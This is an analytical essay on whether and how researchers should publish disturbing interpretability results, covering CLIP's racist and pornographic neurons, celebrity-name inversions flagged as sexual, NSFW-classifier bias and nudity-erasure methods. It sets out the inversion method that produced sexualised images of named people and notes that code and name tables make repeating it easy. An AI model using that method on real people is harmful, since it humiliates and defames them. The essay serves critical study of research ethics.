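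Testing a model's output can provide better evidence of likely harm. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021) had the language model GPT-3 continue the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. The continuation contained violent language in 66 cases, and significantly less often when the phrase named other religious groups. The 0.52 figure lacks this kind of comparison between groups. But the study counted words such as "shooting", which don't show whether Muslims were the perpetrators or the victims. *MIRAGE* (2026), a newer audit of language models, addresses this by labelling a continuation as violent only if it casts the group as perpetrators or ties it to danger. It does not count neutral news reports.

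Similar evidence exists for the subject of neuron 1257. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues found that CLIP misclassified images of Black people as non-human more often than images of other racial groups. This finding measures the danger better than any picture of the neuron, because it concerns how CLIP classifies photographs of people. It does not show that neuron 1257 causes the errors.

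To show that, researchers would have to change the neuron and see what happens. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, did this for ten neurons in the CLIP model that Goh and colleagues had studied, setting each neuron's activation to zero or doubling it and measuring how much CLIP's final output changed. All ten had almost perfect selectivity scores, meaning that they responded far more to their supposed subject than to anything else, so selectivity could not distinguish between them. Selectivity combined with this measurement and a robustness test was a better predictor of how well people recognised a neuron's subject than selectivity alone.

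Goh and colleagues ran a more limited check on emotions. They raised the activation of the most important neuron for an emotion word while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the image then matched the word better. They report no such test for the terrorism neuron or neuron 1257.

### What Microscope displayed

OpenAI's Microscope site held "millions of images" when it opened in 2020, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*. OpenAI wrote that visualising a whole network could take hundreds of hours of GPU time, and that the site cut the wait from minutes to seconds. In March 2021, OpenAI added optimised pictures, dataset examples and matching texts for every neuron in the CLIP model RN50x4, and its announcement mentions no exclusions.

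The catalogue included pornographic content. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) reproduce the Microscope page for neuron 1543 and report phallic shapes in the optimised picture and sexual content in the dataset examples. The list of matching texts is full of erotic words, and one entry is almost identical to the text that Goh and colleagues print for their pornography neuron, so the two neurons are probably the same. Neither the reproduced page nor Birhane and colleagues' account indicates a warning, cover or filter. OpenAI may have hidden content on other pages, but a nudity filter that missed this neuron would have worked poorly.

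OpenAI's choice of photographs probably kept the worst material off the site. The dataset examples for neuron 1543 came from ImageNet and from YFCC, a collection of pictures that Flickr users had shared under open licences. YFCC was part of CLIP's training data, but OpenAI kept the much larger set of images from its web crawl private, much as Yahoo had done with its photographs. This choice did not protect the people in the Flickr pictures, who had agreed to let others reuse a photograph, but hardly to appear as examples of what activates a neuron for pornography or mental illness.

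Two groups that reused Microscope's material were more cautious than OpenAI. Birhane and colleagues audited LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions that its makers had filtered with CLIP. They blurred their offensive screenshots of it by hand and moved them to an appendix behind a blank page. The Microscope page appears later in the same appendix, but its caption, unlike those of the search screenshots, does not mention blurring. Hough, Liu and Ryan, in *CLIP enrichment circuits*, studied a smaller CLIP model and blurred explicit text and images until the reader chose to reveal them. Each neuron in their diagrams linked to its Microscope page, where the blurring no longer protected readers.

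Hough and colleagues' study also shows why labels need checking. One neuron seemed to combine the written word "you" with bloody wounds. They traced its inputs to a separate source for each subject, but estimated that the "you" source supplied 99.66 per cent of the activation on the neuron's optimised picture. All the dataset examples and most of the optimised pictures showed "you". A curator who removed this neuron for its violent label would therefore have removed mostly pictures of the word "you".

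OpenAI's launch post still links to Microscope, but it is uncertain whether the CLIP pages still work. In 2025, Bocini built a new browser for the 2,560 neurons of one layer. Goh and colleagues left much of their evidence to Microscope, so if a page disappears, readers have to remake its pictures themselves. OpenAI released the weights needed to do this, and Ecosyste.ms' *clip-featurevis* lists OpenAI's public code for reproducing some of the article's diagrams. The same openness let other people generate explicit images from CLIP in later years, regardless of what Microscope showed.

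### Completeness and the demeaning of groups

A complete catalogue lets outsiders find what its makers missed or chose not to discuss. Birhane and colleagues used neuron 1543, which responds to pornography, as indirect evidence of what was in CLIP's private training data. The inference is sound, since a network is unlikely to develop such a neuron without having seen pornography, but it doesn't show how much the data contained.

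Goh and colleagues also lacked some of the knowledge needed to interpret the neurons. The optimised picture for a South African neuron contained the word "Imbewu", which they learned was the title of a South African television drama. They suspected that CLIP's three Africa neurons differed in interesting ways, but wrote that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the differences. People from the places concerned could interpret these neurons better, provided that they can see the pictures. Some biases are also hard to foresee. Goh and colleagues suggest that CLIP might treat parents differently if a child's drawing hangs in the background, and a curator looking for nudity and swastikas would not think to keep or remove a neuron that responds to children's drawings.

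If OpenAI had dropped the sexual and violent neurons without saying so, as some tools for image generators later did with features, it would also have distorted other people's counts. Hough and colleagues, for example, downloaded Microscope's pictures for several layers to measure how much the last block of the network changes each neuron. They found that about 86 per cent of the neurons got more than 90 per cent of their input from the shortcut around the block.

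However, publishing such images can cause a harm that did not arise in the case of Yahoo's filter. OpenAI's post uses the term "representational harm" for harms from the model such as the denigration of individuals or groups, but publishing a picture can denigrate people too. A grid of dataset examples for neuron 1257 would probably put photographs of real dark-skinned people next to gorillas, a comparison that has a long history as a racist insult and that viewers would understand at a glance. This would harm the people in the photographs most directly, but it would also harm others who share their skin colour and had no say in the publication.

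Warnings and blurring work badly against this kind of harm. A warning helps readers who would rather look away, but the group objects to the comparison being in circulation at all. Blurring the faces would protect the individuals in the grid but leave the comparison intact. Text has an advantage over pictures because a writer can state the association and reject it in the same sentence, as OpenAI did for neuron 1257. Someone can easily copy a picture without the sentence that rejects the association. The Microscope page for neuron 1543, as Birhane and colleagues reproduce it, has a number, texts and pictures but no comment from the researchers. If the page for neuron 1257 had the same layout, OpenAI's rejection of the association was on a different website from the insulting comparison.

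Hiding the finding would be worse, however. The people whom CLIP misclassifies have the strongest interest in knowing about it, and a company that leaves out such neurons to spare their feelings also protects itself from embarrassment. The press coverage suggests that words were enough to inform the public. Kahn (2021), in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you*, described the associations with terrorism, immigration and gorillas in a few plain sentences, quoted Goh as seeing "a lot of stereotyping in the model", and did not question OpenAI's decision to publish. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) says the research could help reduce bias, while Boing Boing's *OpenAI discovers its visual AI can be fooled by written notes* (2021) is mostly about CLIP mistaking an apple for an iPod when someone writes "iPod" on it. HotHardware's *OpenAI's Complex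 Visual AI System Tripped Up By Stray Text* treats a serious finding flippantly, saying that CLIP is perhaps "a little bit racist".

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that a fairly small number of extra training examples might break the unwanted associations. OpenAI wrote in its own post, published the same day, that they were likely to remain even after further training. Neither written coverage nor pictures could settle this disagreement, which would require testing CLIP before and after such training.

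OpenAI could have kept the catalogue complete and still done more for the people it demeans. It could have listed every neuron's number, scores and a short description, but put the pictures for neurons such as 1257 behind a click, with the researchers' comment beside them. For neuron 1257, it could have left out the dataset examples altogether and said so in a note. The optimised picture would need the same care if it showed a face. These changes would not have settled whether neuron 1257 responds only to dark colours and shapes or has picked up a racist association from captions, which is the main scientific question about it. The word test that the team used for terrorism might have helped, because a neuron that responds to the written word "gorilla" and to written names for Black people is reacting to more than colour.

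## Images of death and of named people drawn from CLIP, 2022 to 2024

Goh and colleagues had studied CLIP models built as convolutional networks. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) studied CLIP models built as vision transformers, a newer design, and published pictures for a feature that seemed to respond to death. Two years later, some of the same researchers optimised images to match written prompts and found that the names of celebrities, and even the words "a beautiful landscape", could lead to sexual images. Only the 2024 paper has a content warning, on its front page, but the warning does nothing for the people in the pictures, who are identified by name.

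### A feature for "morbidity"

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch. Ghiasi and colleagues define a feature as one position in that list and measure its activity by adding up its values over all the patches. They started from noise and adjusted the image for 400 steps to raise this sum, using eight copies at each step with random shifts, colour changes and added noise. The resulting pictures were illegible for several parts of the transformer, but the method worked for the wide layer inside each block, where information is spread over 3,072 positions instead of 768.

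In the tenth layer of a CLIP model, Ghiasi and colleagues found a feature whose optimised picture resembles skulls beside tombstones. The ImageNet photographs that activated it most include bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. Because these look quite different from one another, the researchers suggest that the feature responds to the idea of morbidity and not to a shape or texture. They make the same argument for a music feature, whose photographs include loudspeakers, a record player and a performer.

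The text and appendices contain no content warning, ethics statement, or notice that the researchers left anything out because it was disturbing. According to the captions, each set shows seven of the ten photographs that most activate the feature. Ghiasi and colleagues also cut the music set to seven, so they probably shortened the sets for layout reasons. But they do not explain how they chose the seven, and the label is only right if the three missing photographs fit it too. Readers can't easily look those up, because the captions give the layer but not the feature's number.

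The printed photographs show skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons, which one would expect from Halloween or horror films, so the feature may represent horror rather than death. A feature for death, unlike one for horror, should also respond to a hearse or a funeral wreath, but Ghiasi and colleagues report no test of this. A reader who can see the photographs can check whether the blood and the zombies are make-up, which they can't tell from the words "bloody weapons".

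The paper's broader claim is that CLIP has features for both concepts and objects, and the music feature supports this just as well as the morbid one. Authors worried about upsetting readers could have printed the loudspeaker images and described the skeletons in words. There was little need to worry, though, since most adults have seen zombies and skeletons before.

### Optimising an image to match a prompt

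Model inversion means optimising an image until the model matches it to a chosen label or text. It differs from activation maximisation in its target, which is the model's final output and not a feature inside it. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, applied it to CLIP. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another part turns a text into an embedding of the same length. For a prompt p, the researchers look for the image x that in effect maximises

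cos( V(A(x)), T(p) ) − α · TV(x) − β · ‖x‖₁

where V(A(x)) is the embedding of a randomly altered copy of the image, T(p) is the embedding of the prompt and cos is the cosine similarity between them. TV(x) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, ‖x‖₁ adds up the absolute pixel values, and α and β set the strength of the two penalties. The alterations rotate, shift, rescale and recolour the image, and sometimes add noise. The image starts as noise at 64 by 64 pixels, grows to 128 by 128 after 900 steps and to 224 by 224 after 1,800, and is finished after 3,400.

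Goh had needed a generator to get legible pictures out of Yahoo's filter, and it was sometimes unclear what the generator had contributed. Kazemi and colleagues used no generator or photographs, and their two penalties only favour smooth and simple pictures, so any nudity in an inverted image must come from CLIP.

Many of the results are charming. For example, a prompt about a panda as a mad scientist produces an image of one. The researchers describe the images for several actors' names as "completely recognizable". Recognisability is useful evidence of what CLIP has learned about a person, but it is also why a sexual image made this way can harm that person.

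### Harmless prompts and sexual results

Kazemi and colleagues report NSFW images for three prompts with no sexual meaning: "A beautiful landscape", one asking for a map of Africa, and one asking for a scientist doing groundbreaking research. They checked the images with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, a classifier that blacks out NSFW images. For the landscape prompt, the checker flagged the results of three runs that started from different noise. The paper gives no rate for any of the prompts, so a reader can't tell whether such results are typical or whether the researchers found them after many attempts.

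To look for a cause, they compared the embeddings of the prompt and the inverted image with those of 11,913 words, made up of 10,000 common English words and lists of obscenities, insults and body parts. The 20 words closest to the prompt, "A beautiful landscape", were all innocent, such as "scenic" and "mountains". Most of the 20 closest to the inverted image were obscenities or ethnic slurs. The added lists make up about a sixth of the words, so only about three of any 20 would come from them by chance. The image's embedding is therefore unusually close to offensive words. But closeness to slurs is not evidence of nudity, and the result does not show what a person would see in the picture.

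Another experiment gives better evidence because it did not rely on an NSFW classifier. For the prompt "A successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98 of 100 inverted images as men. When the researchers added the word "female", it classified all 100 as women, and the researchers themselves noticed bras and partial nudity in many of the images, though they do not say how many. The prompt did not name anyone or mention clothes or bodies.

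### The counts for nine celebrities

Next, they made 100 images for each of nine celebrities' names and counted how many the checker flagged. They repeated this with two other CLIP models of the same size, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on LAION-2B, a larger public collection of the same kind. The paper seems to treat five of the celebrities as women and four as men.

| Model | Average flagged per 100, names treated as female (range) | Average flagged per 100, male names (range) | Gap |
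|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 66.2 (9 to 94) | 14.0 (7 to 22) | 52.2 |
| Trained on LAION-400M | 36.8 (20 to 53) | 11.0 (3 to 19) | 25.8 |
| Trained on LAION-2B | 17.2 (6 to 43) | 10.5 (1 to 25) | 6.7 |

The sample has only nine names, and the researchers do not explain how they chose them. A rough test is to check how often assigning the labels "male" and "female" at random would produce a gap this large. There are 126 ways to label four of the nine names male. For OpenAI's CLIP, 4 of them give a gap at least as large as the real one. For the LAION-400M model, only the real division does, because every name treated as female has a higher count than every male name. For the LAION-2B model, 35 do. Its gap comes from a single name with 43 flagged images, and without that name the female average falls to 10.75, almost the same as the male average.

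The average for OpenAI's CLIP also obscures large differences between names. Four of the five names treated as female produced 60 or more flagged images, but the fifth produced 9. The paper misspells that person's name, and if the prompt had the same mistake, CLIP may not have strongly associated it with them. However, the same name produced 50 flagged images with the LAION-400M model.

Kazemi and colleagues see the lower LAION-2B counts as a sign that the choice of training data matters. They note that earlier researchers had found explicit images in LAION-400M, which would fit the higher counts there. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare how much pornography the two collections contain, and OpenAI never published its training data.

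### How much of the gap could be classifier error?

All these counts come from a program that makes mistakes, and such programs make more mistakes on some people than on others. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three NSFW classifiers on two sets of ordinary photographs, about 11,000 in each, that show people but contain nothing explicit, so any flag was a false alarm. All three classifiers flagged women more often than men. On captioned web images, the worst of them flagged 18.5 per cent of the women and 0.7 per cent of the men, most often when the women were doing something ordinary such as sport or posing for a camera. Heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced this classifier centred on faces. In one photograph, the heatmap highlighted a woman's face, although a man with much more bare skin stood beside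 her.

Stable Diffusion's safety checker, one of the three, was much less biased by sex. In the web images, it wrongly flagged 5.5 per cent of the women and 4.1 per cent of the men. In a set of everyday scenes, the rates were 1.25 per cent for women and 1.24 per cent for men. In the web images, it also made more errors on people with lighter skin (5.2 per cent against 1.6) and on those aged 15 to 29 (6.8 per cent against 4.0 for ages 30 to 64).

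If these rates held for inverted images, false alarms would add at most about 1.4 points to the difference between the sexes. That is 3 per cent of the gap for OpenAI's CLIP, 6 per cent for the LAION-400M model and 21 per cent for the LAION-2B model. The worst classifier in the audit, with a difference of 17.9 points, could account for only about a third of the gap for OpenAI's CLIP, but about 70 per cent of the gap for the LAION-400M model and more than the whole gap for the LAION-2B model.

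There are three reasons to be less confident than this arithmetic suggests. One is that the checker may also miss explicit images, and may miss them more often when they show men. Write e for the share of images that are explicit, s for the share of explicit images the checker catches and f for its false alarm rate. The share it flags is then

s · e + f · (1 − e)

Suppose the checker catches every explicit image for the female names. With f at 5.5 per cent, 66.2 flags per 100 would mean that about 64 of the images are explicit. If the images for the male names were explicit just as often, 14 flags per 100 would mean that the checker caught only about one in five of them. This could happen if men's bare chests count as explicit as well as women's. Leu and colleagues found that women's faces were a stronger signal for the classifiers than men's bare torsos. They did not measure how many explicit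 images the classifiers missed, which would be the most useful number here, partly because they lacked a reliable set of explicit pictures and partly because of understandable ethical concerns about downloading and possessing one.

The checker may also behave differently on inverted images, which do not look like the photographs in the audit. In the audit, it wrongly flagged only 1.1 per cent of photographs without people. At that rate, three landscapes from independent inversion runs would all be wrongly flagged about once in 700,000 tries. Either the landscapes really contain something sexual, or inverted images trigger the checker for some other reason. Leu and colleagues found that it mistakes sausages, bananas and doughnuts for explicit content, so odd shapes may be enough to trigger it.

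The most serious problem is that the checker is also built on CLIP. It flags an image if its CLIP embedding is close enough to any of 17 concepts, which the checker's makers have not disclosed. In CLIP, the name with 94 flagged images lies close to many sexual words. An image optimised to match that name may end up close to the same words, and the checker may then flag it even if a person would see nothing sexual. In that case, the flags would partly repeat the result of the word comparison.

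This is a realistic worry, because an image can match a CLIP embedding almost perfectly and still look like noise to people, as Fort and Whitaker point out in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025). *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 10,000 captions of everyday scenes. Kazemi and colleagues' method had by far the highest similarity score between images and captions, 61.4 against 38.6 for the paper's own method. But it did much worse on FID, which measures how far images are from real photographs, with 140.1 against 72.5. D'Orazio and colleagues think Kazemi's method overfits the embedding, so CLIP rates its images as closer to the captions than a person would.

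The same problem affects the comparison between models. The checker uses OpenAI's CLIP, so patterns that exploit another OpenAI model may fool it more easily than patterns that exploit a model trained on LAION. This, rather than cleaner training data, could explain some of the fall in the female average from 66 to 37 and 17, but it would not explain the difference between the two LAION models.

### What readers would need to see

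Kazemi and colleagues' counts therefore still have several possible explanations: CLIP may sexualise certain women, the checker may fail to flag shirtless men, or CLIP's embeddings may match one another on images in which people would see little. Looking at a fair sample of the images would largely settle which is right, but further statistics on the flags alone could not. The counts are the paper's most precise evidence, but they cannot completely replace the pictures.

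The sample would have to include images that the checker did not flag, especially of the men, and it should be random. Kazemi and colleagues printed four celebrity pictures as examples of NSFW results, three of women and one of a man. The man is not among the nine people in the table, so readers can't tell how often images of him were flagged. One of the women had only 9 flagged images in 100. If her picture came from OpenAI's CLIP, as most pictures in the paper did, it shows an unusual result, but readers who look only at the figure will think it is typical.

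The paper could have shown all this without a recognisable face. A few people who did not know the prompts could have sorted several hundred images, with the faces covered, into explicit and not explicit, and the paper could have reported how often they agreed with one another and with the checker. A handful of examples, also anonymous, would then show readers what the sorters meant by "explicit". The clothed portraits in the paper already support the separate claim that CLIP can draw a particular person's face.

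Even a perfect sample would not show how CLIP behaves in ordinary use, as Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge. People normally use CLIP to score existing images against captions. Inversion searches all possible images for one with an extreme score, and the result may be unlike any image CLIP would ever be given. If inverting a person's name produces a sexualised image, that does not mean CLIP would match a normal photograph of that person with a sexual caption.

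Kazemi and colleagues also ran a test closer to CLIP's normal use, finding the words nearest to a real photograph of one celebrity. The nearest 200 included several sexual words, but also many like "eyes", "actress" and "smile". Since the added lists make up a sixth of the vocabulary, 200 words picked at random would include about 32 from them. A few sexual words are weak evidence without the same test on photographs of other people. The test is still a good one, and a larger version would need no synthetic nudity.

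### The warning, the red squares and the code

The front page has a warning about "sexually explicit images and language" and offensive, distressing content. The warning omits that some of the images depict real people, which is perhaps what a reader would most want to know before opening the file at work or showing it to students. The NeurIPS conference's page for the paper by Kazemi and colleagues, which has no images, includes the abstract but not the warning.

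Nine pictures illustrate the three harmless prompts. In the caption, the researchers write that the checker flagged all the images "with red squares". They do not explain, there or in the text, whether the squares are drawn around the pictures or cover part of them, though the wording fits a mark better than a cover. If the squares are only marks, readers see the pictures in full but are primed to expect something sexual, and may find it for that reason. If the squares hide part of the pictures, they are redactions, and the researchers should have said so in the caption. In the text, they mention no cover for the celebrity pictures.

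The paper also treats offensive words inconsistently. It masks some letters of a common swear word and of one racial slur but prints several other ethnic slurs in full. It prints long lists of the words nearest to four celebrities' names, including many sexual insults. Words can demean a named person, as images can. A count of sexual words for each name would have been more informative than the lists, because the two men's lists also contain some sexual terms and are hard to compare with the women's without counts.

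Kazemi and colleagues released their code. A modified copy by zer0int (2024), *CLIPInversion*, includes their original instructions, which repeat the content warning. The example command in those instructions inverts "The map of the African continent", one of the three harmless prompts that had produced flagged images, so first-time users may get an explicit image without asking for one. The copy also accepts a picture in place of a prompt, and zer0int cautions that innocent pictures can lead to NSFW results. Sceptics can use the code to check the findings, which is a good reason to release it. But with both the code and a table of names and success rates, anyone who wants sexual pictures of those people can also see which names to try.

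### "We did not seek this"

Kazemi and colleagues write in their impact statement that they "have not intentionally sought to create any NSFW images". They used no sexual prompts, and they regard the behaviour as inherent in CLIP. This is a fair account of how the problem first appeared, but it fits the later counts less well. The checker flagged 743 of the 2,700 images in the table. By the time the researchers ran the names through the second and third models, they knew roughly what would come out. They had a good scientific reason to continue, but the images were no longer accidental. They also chose to print four of them, a decision they do not discuss in the statement.

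There is a serious case for printing them. CLIP's text encoder is part of Stable Diffusion and other image generators, so a link between a woman's name and pornography could affect pictures that millions of people make. The women named have a strong interest in the public knowing about it. If a paper reports only a number, critics can reply that the checker is biased, and a picture answers that objection better than a written assurance. The innocent prompt shows that the model is at fault, not a malicious user. The pictures are also crude, so few viewers would mistake them for photographs, and celebrities are used to seeing unwanted images of themselves.

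The case against publishing these pictures starts with the people depicted, who did not agree to appear in them. Viewers see the same thing whether or not the researchers wanted the picture. The caption names each person, so even a poor likeness becomes a picture of them. The pictures are too crude to deceive anyone, but they can still humiliate the people named, and past humiliation of the same kind does not justify more. However the law on intimate images applies, publishing such a picture in a paper does no more for the person in it than a description would. The strongest argument for publication is the public's interest in how a model treats women, but it is odd to serve that interest by treating four particular people the same way.

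Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does CLIP Know My Face?* that the people pictured in training data never agreed to have their photographs used this way. They tested whether a person was in the data by giving CLIP several photographs of that person and a long list of names. If CLIP matched the photographs to the right name often enough, the person was probably in the data. The test worked for some German television performers who appeared only two or four times among LAION-400M's 400 million captioned images. They also warn that someone could make defamatory pictures just by putting a name into a prompt.

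Recognising a face is easier than drawing one, so inversion may not work on the names of such rarely pictured people, and the researchers did not try it. If it did work, the argument that celebrities are used to such pictures would not apply. Researchers who want to repeat the experiment on a broader range of names will have to decide whether to include these people before they run the program, because running it creates the pictures.

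The case against printing is stronger here, mainly because the paper had other evidence for the same point. The pictures of female students show CLIP adding nudity to an innocent prompt without depicting any real person, and the landscapes show that the problem goes beyond people. For the celebrities, averages by sex would have supported the main comparison. The researchers could have replaced the names with letters in the individual counts and shared the names with those who wanted to repeat the work. Printing a named person's sexualised likeness would be justified only if it showed something that nothing else could, and Kazemi and colleagues do not offer such a reason.

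Inversion has since become faster and its images more convincing. Fort and Whitaker's method takes 100 steps and a few seconds on one graphics processor, and they illustrate it with volcanoes and a winter night in Cambridge. D'Orazio and colleagues mostly show landmarks, kitchens and cakes. They cite Kazemi and colleagues for the risk of misuse, and report that in early experiments a safer version of CLIP blocked harmful content. Both papers explain their methods without a sexual image of anyone. A sexual image of a named person made with these methods would look more like a photograph than the 2024 images do, and the researchers who made it could no longer say it was unexpected.

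## Image generators: features removed from tools and figures covered in papers

Kazemi and colleagues got sexual images from CLIP without asking for them. People who work with image generators meet this problem more often, because a generator can draw nearly anything its features represent. Some have released tools that let anyone browse a generator's features and switch them on, so they had to decide which features to include. Others have tried to stop generators from drawing nudity and need to show that they succeeded, which is hard to do without printing nude images. The clearest statement about removed features, however, concerns language models, whose features have no pictures.

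### A removal that Goodfire declared

The interpretability company Goodfire released a sparse autoencoder for the language model Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024. Customers could browse a map of its features and raise or lower them to change the model's answers. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports, in a short section on moderation, that the company had removed about 3.5 per cent of these features and about 30 per cent of those in an autoencoder for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which Goodfire traced to the user chats in its training data.

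The percentages seem to measure how much harmful material each autoencoder had learned. But as Goodfire points out, they also include dead features, which almost never activate. A dead feature has no subject, so nobody loses anything when it goes. Write r for the share removed, d for the share that was dead and h for the share that was harmful. Then

r = d + h

and Goodfire gives only r. For the smaller model, r is 0.30. If 29 of those 30 points were dead features, harmful ones made up 1 per cent of the total. If 5 points were dead, they made up 25 per cent. The larger model's autoencoder could even have had the higher share of harmful features, for example 3 per cent against 1.

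The number of dead features also varies a lot between similar autoencoders. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained two with nearly the same settings on neighbouring blocks of an image generator. Each had 20,480 features, but only one had any dead ones. The gap between 30 and 3.5 per cent may therefore have more to do with training than with crime. Goodfire could have settled this by reporting the number of dead features separately.

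Goodfire also doesn't explain in the post how it decided that a feature was harmful. It does offer safety researchers a way to find out, by emailing the company to ask for the full, unmoderated autoencoders. In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice that it had retired the demo interface and the API, the service through which other programs used the features. Goodfire doesn't say in the notice whether researchers can still get the full autoencoders.

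### Two public explorers for image generators

In 2025, Goodfire released Paint With Ember, a website where users paint with an image generator's features instead of describing a picture in words. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* explains how it works. The generator, SDXL-Turbo, divides a picture into 16 by 16 patches, and a sparse autoencoder splits the activity at each patch into features. When a user paints "animal opening its mouth" onto a dragon, the tool raises that feature in the patches under the brush.

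A searchable map shows all 10,240 features, each with an icon and a label. To make an icon, Goodfire ran the generator on an empty prompt while pushing its activity towards the feature. Goodfire then gave three such pictures, made from different random noise, to the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the label.

Goodfire's post doesn't mention removing any features, although the company had disclosed removing some from the Llama autoencoders. The map appears to include every feature, even dead ones. The layer has 1,280 numbers per patch, and Goodfire made the autoencoder eight times as wide, which gives exactly the 10,240 features in the map. Goodfire could still have hidden particular icons or toned down labels, and it could have told users in one sentence of the post whether it had.

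The icons use a technique from researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, by Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, presents autoencoders for four blocks of the same generator and a demo in which visitors can explore "20K+ features". This page doesn't mention filtering either, and its feature count is less helpful for working out whether any features were removed. At least one of the autoencoders is four times as wide as its layer. Four of that size would have 20,480 features, so the researchers could have removed up to 480 and "20K+" would still be accurate.

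Both autoencoders probably contain sexual features unless someone removed them. SDXL-Turbo is a faster version of the generator SDXL, which often draws nudity when a prompt hints at it. Surkov and colleagues also collected the activations they trained on using 1.5 million captions from LAION-COCO, which includes explicit captions. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a paper on removing nudity from generators, describes 1,000 test prompts that other researchers took from LAION-COCO because a classifier rated them as almost certainly NSFW.

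The risk to identifiable people seems lower. Goodfire found that at the layer it studied, SDXL-Turbo represents a named person with general "human face" features and adds the person's own face in later layers. An icon from that layer is therefore unlikely to be a recognisable portrait. This isn't guaranteed, since Goodfire was surprised to find features at the same layer for particular things such as Munch's *The Scream*, the Oval Office and Buzz Lightyear.

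Filtering such a catalogue one feature at a time would be difficult. Goodfire's autoencoder has no single feature for a whole cat's head, and the company lists nine that cover cats' eyes, fur and close-up faces. A sexual subject could likewise be split among features that each look innocent. Violence may be even harder to filter. Goodfire's post mentions features for "squaring up to fight" and for putting one's hands on one's face in distress, which could appear in a children's cartoon or a murder scene.

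Cywiński and Deja tried to block inappropriate content by suppressing features of the image generator Stable Diffusion. For violent prompts, the Q16 classifier flagged 46.3 per cent of the unmodified generator's pictures as inappropriate, and 46.9 per cent after the intervention. They think their features correspond to visible objects, so the method can remove nudity or blood but not something as abstract as violence. A tool-maker who deletes every feature labelled "blood" may therefore leave most of the violence in place.

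Filtering text prompts would not help much, because users can paint with features without typing anything. Goodfire restricts text prompts in Paint With Ember to style, but only because test users enjoyed that more. Hiding icons would not help much either, since Goodfire's autoencoder is public. Surkov and colleagues found that their features also work in SDXL without further training, so a feature found in the explorer can also steer that slower generator.

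### How researchers remove nudity from a generator

A separate group of researchers wants to remove the ability to draw nudity from the generator itself. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, do this by retraining Stable Diffusion against its own knowledge. A diffusion model starts from noise and, at each step, predicts which part of the current image is noise, so that it can take some away. Write e₀ for the prediction without a prompt and e₁ for the prediction with the prompt "nudity". The difference e₁ − e₀ is what the word contributes. The researchers train a copy of the model so that, when given the word, it predicts

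e₀ − η (e₁ − e₀)

which pushes the picture away from nudity. A larger η pushes harder. With η at 1, the method removed 83 per cent of the nudity but lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7 per cent. With η at 10, the figures were 92 and 34 per cent.

Cywiński and Deja leave the generator's weights alone and suppress features while it draws. To choose the features, they compare prompts that contain the unwanted subject with prompts that do not. The score of feature i is

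m(i) / Σ m(j) − n(i) / Σ n(j)

where m is a feature's average activation on the unwanted subject, n is its average activation on everything else, and each sum runs over all features. A feature scores highly if it takes up a large share of the activity for the unwanted subject and little of the rest. Whenever one of the chosen features is more active than usual, the method multiplies its activation by a negative number.

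This took 205 features for nudity. *SAEmnesia* (2025) describes an autoencoder trained with labels so that each subject ends up in one feature. For nudity, however, suppressing one feature worked poorly, and suppressing two gave the good result. *Empty SPACE* edits the weights in the part of the generator that connects words to the picture, so that a phrase such as "nude woman" leads to "woman with clothes", and sets many of those weights to zero.

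Most of the evidence that these methods work comes from NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts (not the image dataset of the same name). The test prompts come from a set called I2P, and many of them produce nude images without mentioning nudity.

| Paper | What NudeNet's count refers to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | Images with an exposed body part, out of 4,703 | 796 | 134 |
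| Cywiński and Deja | Exposed body parts | 743 | 18 |
| *SAEmnesia*, one feature | Exposed body parts | 743 | 47 |
| *SAEmnesia*, two features | Exposed body parts | 743 | 9 |
| *Empty SPACE*, on SDXL | Images with nudity, from 142 prompts | 61 | 16 |

### What the counts leave open

These numbers are hard to compare. Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with at least one exposed body part each, so those images must contain at least 796 parts, but the other paper counted only 743. The two papers must have set the detector differently or counted differently, even though they started from the same prompts. *Empty SPACE* uses only the 142 prompts most related to nudity. NudeNet flagged 66.9 per cent of the images that an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced from those prompts. Gandikota and colleagues' count for version 1.4, on the full set of prompts, comes to 17 per cent.

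The nudity counts also include body parts that aren't explicit. Of the 743 body parts that NudeNet detected before Cywiński and Deja's intervention, 381 were bellies, armpits or feet, which a person in a swimsuit could show. A method could cut the total by about half by covering only these parts, without removing any explicit content. The papers list the parts separately, so readers can check for this.

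The detector's confidence threshold also changes the result. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) handles this well by defining a separate nudity rate for each threshold, so readers can see whether one method beats another only at a threshold that favors it.

*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) splits nudity into "naked woman" and "naked man" and tries to remove one without the other. When Cywiński and Deja's method was set to remove only naked women, a detector still found 253 female breasts and genitals. In Cywiński and Deja's own paper, the method left 18 body parts of any kind. Neither number is wrong, because the narrower task is harder and the tuning was different, but a reader's idea of how well the method works would depend heavily on which number they saw.

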